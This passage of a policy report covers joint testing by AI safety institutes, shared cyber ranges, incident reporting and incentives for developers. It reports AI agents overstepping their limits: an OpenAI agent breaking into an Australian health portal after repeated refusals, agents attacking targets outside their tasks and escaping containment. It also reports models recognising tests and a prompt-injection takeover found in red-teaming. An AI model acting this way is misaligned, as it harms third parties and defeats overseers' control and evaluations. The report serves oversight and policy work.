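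The Kimi K3 report shows that the two institutes could still test a model together quickly. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so it could still have kept them private when the report came out. Neither institute needed an American developer's permission for the test, which may have made it easier to arrange than a test of an unreleased American model.

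The two institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyber-attacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious result is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

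The test conditions differed between models. The institutes switched off the safeguards of the closed American models so that these models would not refuse. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but this probably made little difference because it attempted the attacks anyway. Moonshot's hosting of the model had a larger effect, because it limited the institutes to a few tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for the other models, which rest on several.

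### What members agreed on and what they left open

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that the Network completed in July, covers tests in which evaluators use existing benchmarks and a program or another model does the grading. NAAIMES is an abbreviation of the Network's new name. Besides the principles from their February list, such as stating a test's purpose and the uncertainty of its result, the members agreed on recommendations that would prevent many of the differences described above:

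- Grade every model by the same criteria, and check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample.
- Record the version of the model, the company hosting it, all settings, and whether safeguards were on.
- Keep the full records of each run, and look through them for cheating, refusals and technical faults.

They also describe preregistration as best practice. Full preregistration requires testers to plan their experiments, draft the report and have both approved before they receive the model. This would make it harder for an institute to soften a finding later to please a developer, because colleagues would already have seen how it intended to present a bad result.

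The members' guidance does not require evaluators to give every model the same prompt. Identical prompts make sense for comparing how models respond to them, but a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. Testers who want to find the limits of each model's ability may have to prompt each one differently. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still use different prompts. To avoid this, they would need to agree on the purpose of the test.

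Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on those tasks. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends adjusting prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and reporting the score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. With the 156 tasks of the 2025 exercise, that would leave 31 to 47 for the final score and increase the margin of error from about 8 points to about 15. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks matters more than the proportion. But with a small test, an institute has to choose between a more precise score and a less biased one, unless it can get more tasks from somebody else.

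The guidance leaves out many of the tests that would matter most to a developer deciding whether to delay a launch, including tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It does not cover agents in depth, although the members say that many of the same practices apply and that they will turn to agents next. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

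Members also left questions open within the area they covered. They have not decided whether running a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps an institute with little money should take first. They do not know how to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if its output does not mention this. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing a complete product instead of the model alone, and Canada's has written about what testers should disclose.

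### Sharing the work of building tests

UK AISI used to adapt public hacking puzzles to test models. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the defences a real attacker would meet. The institute therefore began building its own simulated networks, which take much longer to make.

The most ambitious test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on all 12 attempts. UK AISI built it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*. To succeed, a model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which an attacker can use to log in. Earlier networks contained a route that their builders had planted for the model to find, but this one did not.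 The institute published the result on 1 December 2026 and wrote that the test "was solved the first time we used it", The Jakarta Post reports.

The test took five months to build, and in about the same time models improved enough to beat it. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later finished once. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed the harder Zero Energy in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never completed it. A test that is too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next leaves testers very little time to measure the difference between them.

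Building such a test costs more than running it. Engadget puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so the computing for a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000. If the other nine members of the Network wanted a comparable test, each could spend five months building one, or borrow this one and pay mainly for computing and for staff who can run it safely.

Sharing could also produce new tests faster. A team that needs five months per test can finish about two a year. Five teams that started at different times and shared their results would have a new test every month. Even if coordination added a month to each project, they would have one about every five weeks. Some of these tests would fail quickly, as Zero Energy did, but others would probably be at the right level when the next model arrived.

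Each institute would prefer another to pay for testing, just as developers would with safety research. The 2025 exercise reduced this problem by giving each member the work it could do most cheaply. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten fraud tasks, and its staff translated the test into Kiswahili and graded the answers. A large institute could not easily have hired people who knew both the language and the test so well.

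When institutes share a test, an error in it can also affect all their results. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. If ten institutes had used the same faulty copy, they would all have got the same inflated result, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A leak would also spoil the test for all of them.

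The members would therefore benefit from keeping some tests that only one of them has built. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, gives the results of a separate set of tests that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the "easy" challenges, 30 percent of the "medium", 39 percent of the "hard" and none of the "elite". A reader who looked only at Zero Energy might conclude that the model could break into almost anything. The model also scored higher on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, which suggests that Irregular, like UK AISI, had difficulty predicting which challenges would be hard for a model.

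### Why the score may be too low, too high or unsafe to obtain

UK AISI described the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might have done more with more time or better prompting, and failing a test cannot show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

Too small a computing budget is a common reason for a score that is too low. Testers measure the budget in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. In the 2025 exercise, Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit produced almost no further successes, so the testers could reasonably conclude that the original limit was high enough. In 2026, however, according to UK AISI, Mythos Preview was still improving when the testers stopped at 100 million tokens. A limit that the institutes agree on for one generation of models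 may be far too low for the next, so they have to check it each time.

Criminals might achieve less with a model than the minimum established under test conditions. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching the network. UK AISI had removed the models' usual safeguards, and the models started inside the network. A real attacker would first have to get in, and might trigger an alarm. The institute plans to test models from both inside and outside the next version, which would show how much of their success depended on starting inside.

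Some models recognise that they are in a test. In the 2025 exercise, one agent created a false identity and applied for a US social security number as instructed, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Testers could not tell whether it would have refused if it had treated the situation as real. In English alone, they noticed at least seven signs of such awareness across the two models. Recognition may bias scores in either direction, because a model might also behave better in a test than elsewhere. More realistic tools should make tests harder to recognise, but they will not always be enough. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, although staff had tried to hide both.

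In a cyber test, the testers give a model the means to attack something and rely on isolation to protect everybody else. That isolation can fail, as it did when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026. On 1 October the institute published the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. An institute that borrows a dangerous test needs containment as good as that of the test's builder. If it cannot provide that, it could ask the builder to run the test and send back the full records, then grade them itself.

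### What developers changed after the tests

The clearest documented effect of the institutes' testing is that companies have fixed the flaws it found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. The testers could take over a session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported in the same month that the British and American institutes had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of its protection instead of just blocking that method. Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive, but they are specific enough that the institutes could have contradicted them if they were wrong.

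There is less evidence that institutes have caused delays. The companies attributed the pauses of 2026 mainly to breaches involving their own agents and to their own assessments. In one ambiguous case, UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month for much the same fault, because it would not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI may have acted on the institute's warning or found the problem independently. Neither organisation has published anything that links the report to the decision.

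The Zero Energy report probably changed little at OpenAI, which had already announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cyber-attacks. UK AISI had tested that model before release and may have influenced the company privately at that stage. The visible reaction in December came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of their cyber-risks from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

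When a developer fixes a weakness that an institute has reported, the report may not be the cause. Developers look for weaknesses themselves, and competition does not stop them from fixing the embarrassing ones. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques, and it also used automated searches to find ways around its safeguards. If an institute had reported a few of the same weaknesses while OpenAI was doing this work, it could not claim credit for the whole improvement.

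An institute could measure its own contribution by asking the developer to deposit a sealed list of known weaknesses before the test begins. Suppose the developer lists 20, the institute finds 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The institute has found 4 that the developer did not know about. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of weaknesses. The developer had already found two-thirds of the institute's 12. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, its list of 20 implies a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 24, which leaves about 6 that neither has found. This estimate assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find and that the two teams search independently. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones first, so the true total is probably higher.

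The developer might have found the 4 new weaknesses on its own a week later, so the dates of discovery matter as well. If its team was still searching, the institute could withhold one or two of the less serious findings for a few days to see whether the team found them too. It should not do this with a dangerous flaw in a model that people are already using. To show whether the test delayed the launch, the developer could tell the institute its planned launch date before the test and later explain any change. A company that always launched on the planned day, whatever the testers found, would be treating the test as a formality.

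Outsiders without access to such records can compare models that an institute tested with models it did not. For example, UK AISI tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, but did not test Mythos 5.1. If other researchers later found more serious faults in the safeguards of Mythos 5.1 than in those of Mythos 5.2, that would be weak evidence that the British test had helped, because Anthropic had two more months to improve the later model and American bodies had tested the earlier one. The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern held across many models and several developers.

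## Sharing findings and incident reports across borders

A developer bears some of the harm from a failure only if somebody discovers it and traces it to the developer's model. In the two-developer example, secrecy therefore lowers b, the share of the harm that the developer bears. Suppose customers and courts would make a developer bear half the harm of any accident they traced to it, but they trace only one accident in four. The developer then bears 1/8 of the harm on average, which is below the 1/6 at which both developers would want a binding agreement to test. If incident reporting let customers and courts trace three accidents in four, the share would rise to 3/8, and both developers would gain from such an agreement.

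News of one failure can also expose others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its old records for similar cases, and Anthropic then searched its own. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, 15 days of review cost as much as OpenAI had committed to UK AISI's Alignment Project. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that work on making models do what people intend now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power. That self-reported figure is at least double the 5 percent that Gan's race model assumes for safety.

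### How disclosure can backfire

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes several ways sharing can do harm. Testers need certain techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal who obtained those techniques could do the same. A leaked result can point a competing state towards research it had not thought promising. If an institute passes on a company's trade secrets, the company may stop giving it information, and most institutes cannot force it to resume.

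Rivals can also learn from an unreleased model's score how far ahead its developer is. In theoretical models of the AI race, this knowledge can make closely matched companies hurry.

Incident reports carry a legal risk for the company that writes them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. California's legal complaint against OpenAI, for example, lists 80 incidents that OpenAI itself had reported. A company may therefore write vaguer reports and, if it has to report only the incidents it finds, may also stop looking for them.

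### What the British and American institutes should share

Thurnherr argues that Britain and the United States have their own reasons to share information with the rest of the Network. If the institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing information also builds trust and lets other institutes take on some of the work.

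To decide whether to share something, Thurnherr asks whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would help somebody misuse AI or catch up with the leaders. The answers produce three tiers:

- Share by default: standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, lessons in running an institute, and definitions of an AI incident.
- Decide case by case: unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and the results of evaluations once a model is on the market.
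- Share only with a trusted ally, if at all: results before release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets, and reports of cyber incidents at developers.

The default tier has held up well. Members of the Network have since agreed on evaluation practices, and several use Britain's Inspect software. The middle tier may have been too cautious about results, because UK AISI published unflattering findings on released models in 2026 and the leading developers kept giving it access. However, the institute has not yet published such a finding against a developer's wishes.

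The paper treats Britain and the United States as having privileged access to developers. In September 2026, the US government asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute, which then needed information from the Americans. Thurnherr had warned that either institute might lose its advantage and that the tiers would need frequent revision.

The top tier needs the largest change. Thurnherr wanted to keep detailed cyber incident reports from the Network because thieves might learn from them how to steal a model. That makes sense when a developer is the victim of an attack, but in 2026 developers' own agents attacked other organisations. Secrecy about those attacks leaves the victims exposed, and they may be in another member's country. Thurnherr does allow for less detailed reports, and a short notice that an agent has entered a particular system would reveal little about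 how to steal the model.

The table keeps most of Thurnherr's caution but sends incident reports to more people.

| Information | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The public, except that techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities go to one partner | General methods help every tester, but these techniques also help criminals |
| Test items | One partner, or any member that will run the test securely | A leak lets models learn the answers |
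| Scores | One partner before release, the Network and the public afterwards | An early score tells rivals who is ahead |
| Vulnerabilities | Whoever can repair the flaw, then the Network, then the public after the repair | Attackers could use an unrepaired flaw |
| Incident reports | The victim and its government at once, the Network in summary within days, the public after repairs | Other developers and governments can search their own records |
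| Model details | One partner, with the developer's consent | Few institutes need them, and a thief could use them |

### An Australian government portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, read internal files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

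OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact low. Even so, Australia took more than three months to learn of the breach, confirm it and tell the public.

| Interval (Australian dates) | Length | What held things up | Rule that would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach | Monitor agents' internet use and review warnings within days |
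| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI wanted more facts before telling Australia | Tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery, even if the facts are incomplete |
| 10 to 11 September | 36 hours | Nobody at the agency noticed OpenAI's email | Name one contact point in each country and staff it day and night |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the flaw before telling Australia's signals intelligence agency | Pass on a developer's warning within 24 hours, before confirming it |
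| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The agency had not told Australia's AI Safety Institute | Copy the institute into every such warning |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Ministers had not yet announced the breach | Publish a summary by a fixed date after the repair |

The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have moved the notice up by 26 days, to 15 August. Kwon explained why the company had waited and accepted that it had been wrong. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he says OpenAI has learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and that it now notifies affected parties immediately.

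About two-thirds of the time between the breach and OpenAI's email passed before the company discovered the breach, so no deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened that part. Anthropic had a similar problem with a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

Developers can detect such behaviour earlier if they monitor the connection between an agent and the internet. In the Australian case the portal had refused the agent's requests, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An automatic warning when an agent keeps trying after a refusal might have alerted staff the same day. Harmless agents are refused too, so there would also be false alarms,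 and a rule would need to set a deadline for reviewing the warnings.

Australia's own systems missed the breach, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet without being caught. Its notice led to a public apology, a government task force and a parliamentary hearing, so another company might decide it is better off staying silent.

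Some of the delay came from the government. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cyber-security staff found the email in a daily check. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He had some reason to want this while attackers could still exploit the flaw, but the agency had taken the portal offline on 15 September. A fixed publication date would have stopped the company and the government from agreeing to stay quiet for longer.

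### Channels that exist and channels people have proposed

A reporting rule needs a trigger (the event that starts the duty to report), a deadline, a recipient and a penalty for not reporting. The table compares the main schemes. The Californian entry follows SB 53 as passed in 2025, and the European entry combines the EU's AI Act with the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with it.

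| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Canada partnership, 13 October 2026 | None stated | None stated | The two governments | None stated |
| US task force demand, October 2026 | A security incident involving a developer's model | Immediately | The federal government and those affected | Unspecified |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, or another public safety authority in the urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
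| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours | The state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, such as death, grave damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
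| OECD common reporting framework, 2025 | An AI incident or hazard | None | Whoever adopts the form | None |
| Scientists' proposed registry, 13 October 2026 | A security incident in which containment fails | None stated | A new international body, and eventually the public | None stated |

The partnership between Britain and Canada is the only one of these schemes designed for two institutes to inform each other. The UK government says the two countries will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, consider lending each other staff, and share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Those channels suit secrets such as an unrepaired flaw, because officials already have secure lines and know whom to call. But the announcement puts no duty on developers. If the agent had entered a Canadian portal,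 OpenAI could have waited just as long, and the partnership would only have helped Canada tell Britain afterwards.

The American demand covers more incidents, but its enforcement is unclear. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents involving unreleased models. Anthropic then disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded that developers must report incidents at once. It warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The statement did not explain how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose,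 according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said it was considering mandatory incident reporting. On 12 November, officials were still working on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 3 December the White House announced dates by which companies should hire auditors and set up internal controls, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no date for incident reporting.

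### Choosing the trigger

The Australian breach would probably not have triggered California's reporting duty, because it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to officials, even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU about that attack. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient for dealing with rogue AI systems, but GovAI objects that the act does not require an independent investigation of an incident.

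Reports limited to serious harm arrive too late for other developers to prevent the same accident. In October, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices with a trigger that does not depend on harm. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant steps that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker tricked the agent into the act, the act does not count, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Australian breach appears to be a control incident, and an agent's failed attempt to get past the portal's refusals might be a near-miss.

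A trigger this broad produces many more reports. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If each case led to a notice to all ten members of the Network, they would receive over 1,000 messages in total, many of them about trivial events. A common form would let an institute sort these by severity and recognise when several notices describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has designed such a form. The OECD cannot make companies fill it in, but a government could require it under its own law.

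On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations to expand the state's incident reporting duty and to let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Reports would still go first to a state office, so they would not automatically reach Canberra.

### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

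A company that expects to escape detection will report a breach only if it expects silence to cost more. Suppose publicity about a breach would cost it 10, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will expose it. Keeping quiet costs 2 on average and reporting costs 10, so a penalty for concealment, which the company would pay only if exposed, would have to exceed 40 to make reporting cheaper. If the law cut the cost of prompt reporting from 10 to 4, a penalty of just over 10 would be enough.

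In November, US task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. An official said the agencies' existing standards might deter companies from sharing important information. But a company that no longer pays for the harm its agents do has less reason to prevent it, so broad relief could increase the number of incidents as well as the number of reports. A government could avoid much of this problem by reducing fines for companies that report promptly while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It could also bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, so they would have to prove the same facts from other sources.

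### A registry for every country

The scientists' proposal comes closest to a worldwide duty to report failures. Their letter, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, asks developers to keep models capable of cyber-attacks off the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to set containment standards and record failures. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the letter has 463 signatories from 34 countries and demands that developers report containment failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. Other developers could then learn from an accident without waiting for the company responsible to volunteer the details.

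Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter, as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, partly supports his view by describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This weakens the case for treating every incident as a sign that models are escaping human control, but a registry would be useful either way. If most entries were badly configured test environments, developers would know what to fix first, and the repair would probably be cheap.

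Governments would need time to create a new body, but the Network could do part of that body's work sooner. Each member could name a contact point open day and night, and promise to warn the affected country's institute within 24 hours of learning about an incident there. Under this rule, if OpenAI had told the American institute about the Medicare breach on 12 August, Australia would have known by the next day. The members would first have to agree to this, because the Network's mission statement does not require it. They would also need an exception for unrepaired flaws that put other systems at risk. In those cases, the first warning could name the affected system but leave out how the agent got in.

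## Attaching commercial consequences to shared test results

A developer that launches a model with a dangerous fault might lose nothing, even if every member of the Network learns of the fault within a day. Its safety spending will change only if something it values, such as sales or insurance cover, depends on the test result.

How much a developer must lose for skipping the test depends on what it gains by skipping. In the two-developer example, suppose each developer pays a quarter of the harm it causes, so b is 1/4. Each earns 9 if both test, and one that skips alone earns 14 − 1.5 = 12.5. Skipping alone gains it 3.5, so the penalty has to be at least 3.5 to cancel that gain. Both developers would be better off with such a penalty, because without it both skip and each earns 8.5 instead of 9.

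### Six ways a finding could cost a developer money

| Consequence | How an institute's finding would reach it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a market | A regulator treats the finding as a reason to stop sales | Law in the EU; the US has only voluntary testing |
| Fines | The finding helps show that the developer broke a legal duty | Law in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 and Illinois mostly in 2028 |
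| Public procurement | A government buys only models with a satisfactory result | Open to any government for its own purchases; the Network has no common rule |
| Insurance | An insurer charges more or refuses cover after a bad result | Insurers sell AI cover; a link to institutes' tests is an idea |
| Liability in court | A victim uses the finding as evidence of carelessness | Possible under general law; special AI rules are proposals in the US |
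| Required audits | An auditor compares the finding with the developer's safety policy | Illinois requires audits from 2028; US federal audits are a proposal |

A government can usually refuse to buy an untested model without passing a new law, but the effect depends on how much it buys. If public bodies accounted for 10 percent of sales, a company that alone skipped testing would lose 1.4, less than half of the 3.5. Governments can also use their buying power against safeguards. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that could restrict companies' efforts to block government use of their models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

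Charging more to insure untested models would change a developer's decision only if its managers had been ignoring the risk. In the example, an untested model costs its developer 1.5 in expected damages, so a well-informed insurer would charge about 1.5 more to cover it, but the developer had already subtracted that 1.5 from its earnings. Insurance would do more if large customers bought only from insured developers and insurers covered only tested models, because a developer that skipped testing would then lose sales.

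In court, a finding can show that a developer knew of a danger or omitted a test that its competitors ran. Such evidence raises b, but damages alone would remove the gain from skipping only if b rose from 1/4 to 5/6. A good result can also help the defence, so a developer may pay less for a danger that the test missed. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

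### How much of the market a coalition needs

Suppose countries that make up a fraction m of the market bar untested models. If only one player skips testing, its sales are 14(1 − m) and it still expects to pay 1.5 for harm, leaving 14(1 − m) − 1.5. At m = 25 percent, this equals the 9 it would earn by testing. Above 25 percent, it earns more by testing.

A smaller coalition, with between about 15 and 25 percent of the market, can still get one developer to test. If the other developer skips testing, the one that tests has the coalition's customers to itself, which is enough to make testing profitable.

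The coalition may not need the largest market. If that market makes up 40 percent of the total, the other countries hold 60 percent, and a little over two-fifths of them by market size would be enough. The Network's other nine members could therefore try this without the United States. But the 25 percent depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them in a realistic direction raises it:

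| Change to the example | Share of the market the coalition needs |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The required test prevents only half of the expected harm | 30% |
| A skipper can test after its launch and enter the coalition's market late | 31% |
| A lone skipper sells 16 instead of 14 | 34% |

The late-entry case matters because a market-access condition normally lets a developer in as soon as it passes the test. A developer could launch in the rest of the world first, run the test afterwards and keep most of its head start. The last row shows that a market-access condition can work where liability can't. When the only developer to skip the test sells 16, losing a third of its market can make it test, although no amount of liability can.

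The calculation also assumes that each developer has the same market share in every country, but an American developer probably has a larger share at home. If the only developer to skip made 11 of its 14 in the United States, all other countries together could take only 3 from it, so it would still skip.

Any retaliation by the developer's home government would harm the coalition. Two untested models carry an expected harm of 12. If the coalition suffers a quarter of that, getting both developers to test spares it at most 3. Its members would be better off lifting the bar if retaliation harmed them by more than that.

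Finally, the test has to detect the risk. If it prevented less than a sixth of the expected harm, the coalition would be making developers pay more for the test than it was worth, and customers might trust the certified models more than they should.

### What the European Commission can now do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict its market access, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect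 AI models, block market access* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably when the requests went out, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side.

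According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

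On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a recall is the strongest measure in the act and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

A finding by another country's institute does not automatically trigger any of this. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three reporting channels that the AI Office opened in August for people with complaints about AI systems, insiders at AI companies, and businesses that build products on somebody else's model. A foreign institute would probably go to the AI Office directly, since both belong to the Network. The office could then question the developer or repeat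 the test, and its own result would carry legal weight.

The act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3 percent is the higher figure and equals about 11 days' sales. A three-month delay costs more than the fine if the developer loses over 12 percent of that quarter's revenue.

In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year. At that rate, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, and three months' revenue would be $17.5 billion. The act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it would be lower for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's sales had tripled since that year, the maximum would equal less than four days of current revenue.

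In the two-developer example, a fine of 3 percent of sales would take 0.42 from a developer that skips alone, far less than the 3.5 it gains by skipping. The fine would reach 3.5 only if the company's total sales, including other products, came to about 117. The rule therefore deters a company like Google, which has large businesses outside AI, more than it deters one that sells little besides AI.

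Losing access to the market is a larger threat to a developer than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a software company, told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct faults to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a single payment. But a sales ban does little to pressure a developer that uses a model only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. To pressure the developer in such a case, the Commission would need legal grounds to act against the developer's other products.

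Whether developers take the threat seriously depends on how the Commission acts early on. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers, as saying the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". Touzet wants regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That would put the Commission in conflict with the US government, since President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies.

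### Audits in Illinois and plans in Congress

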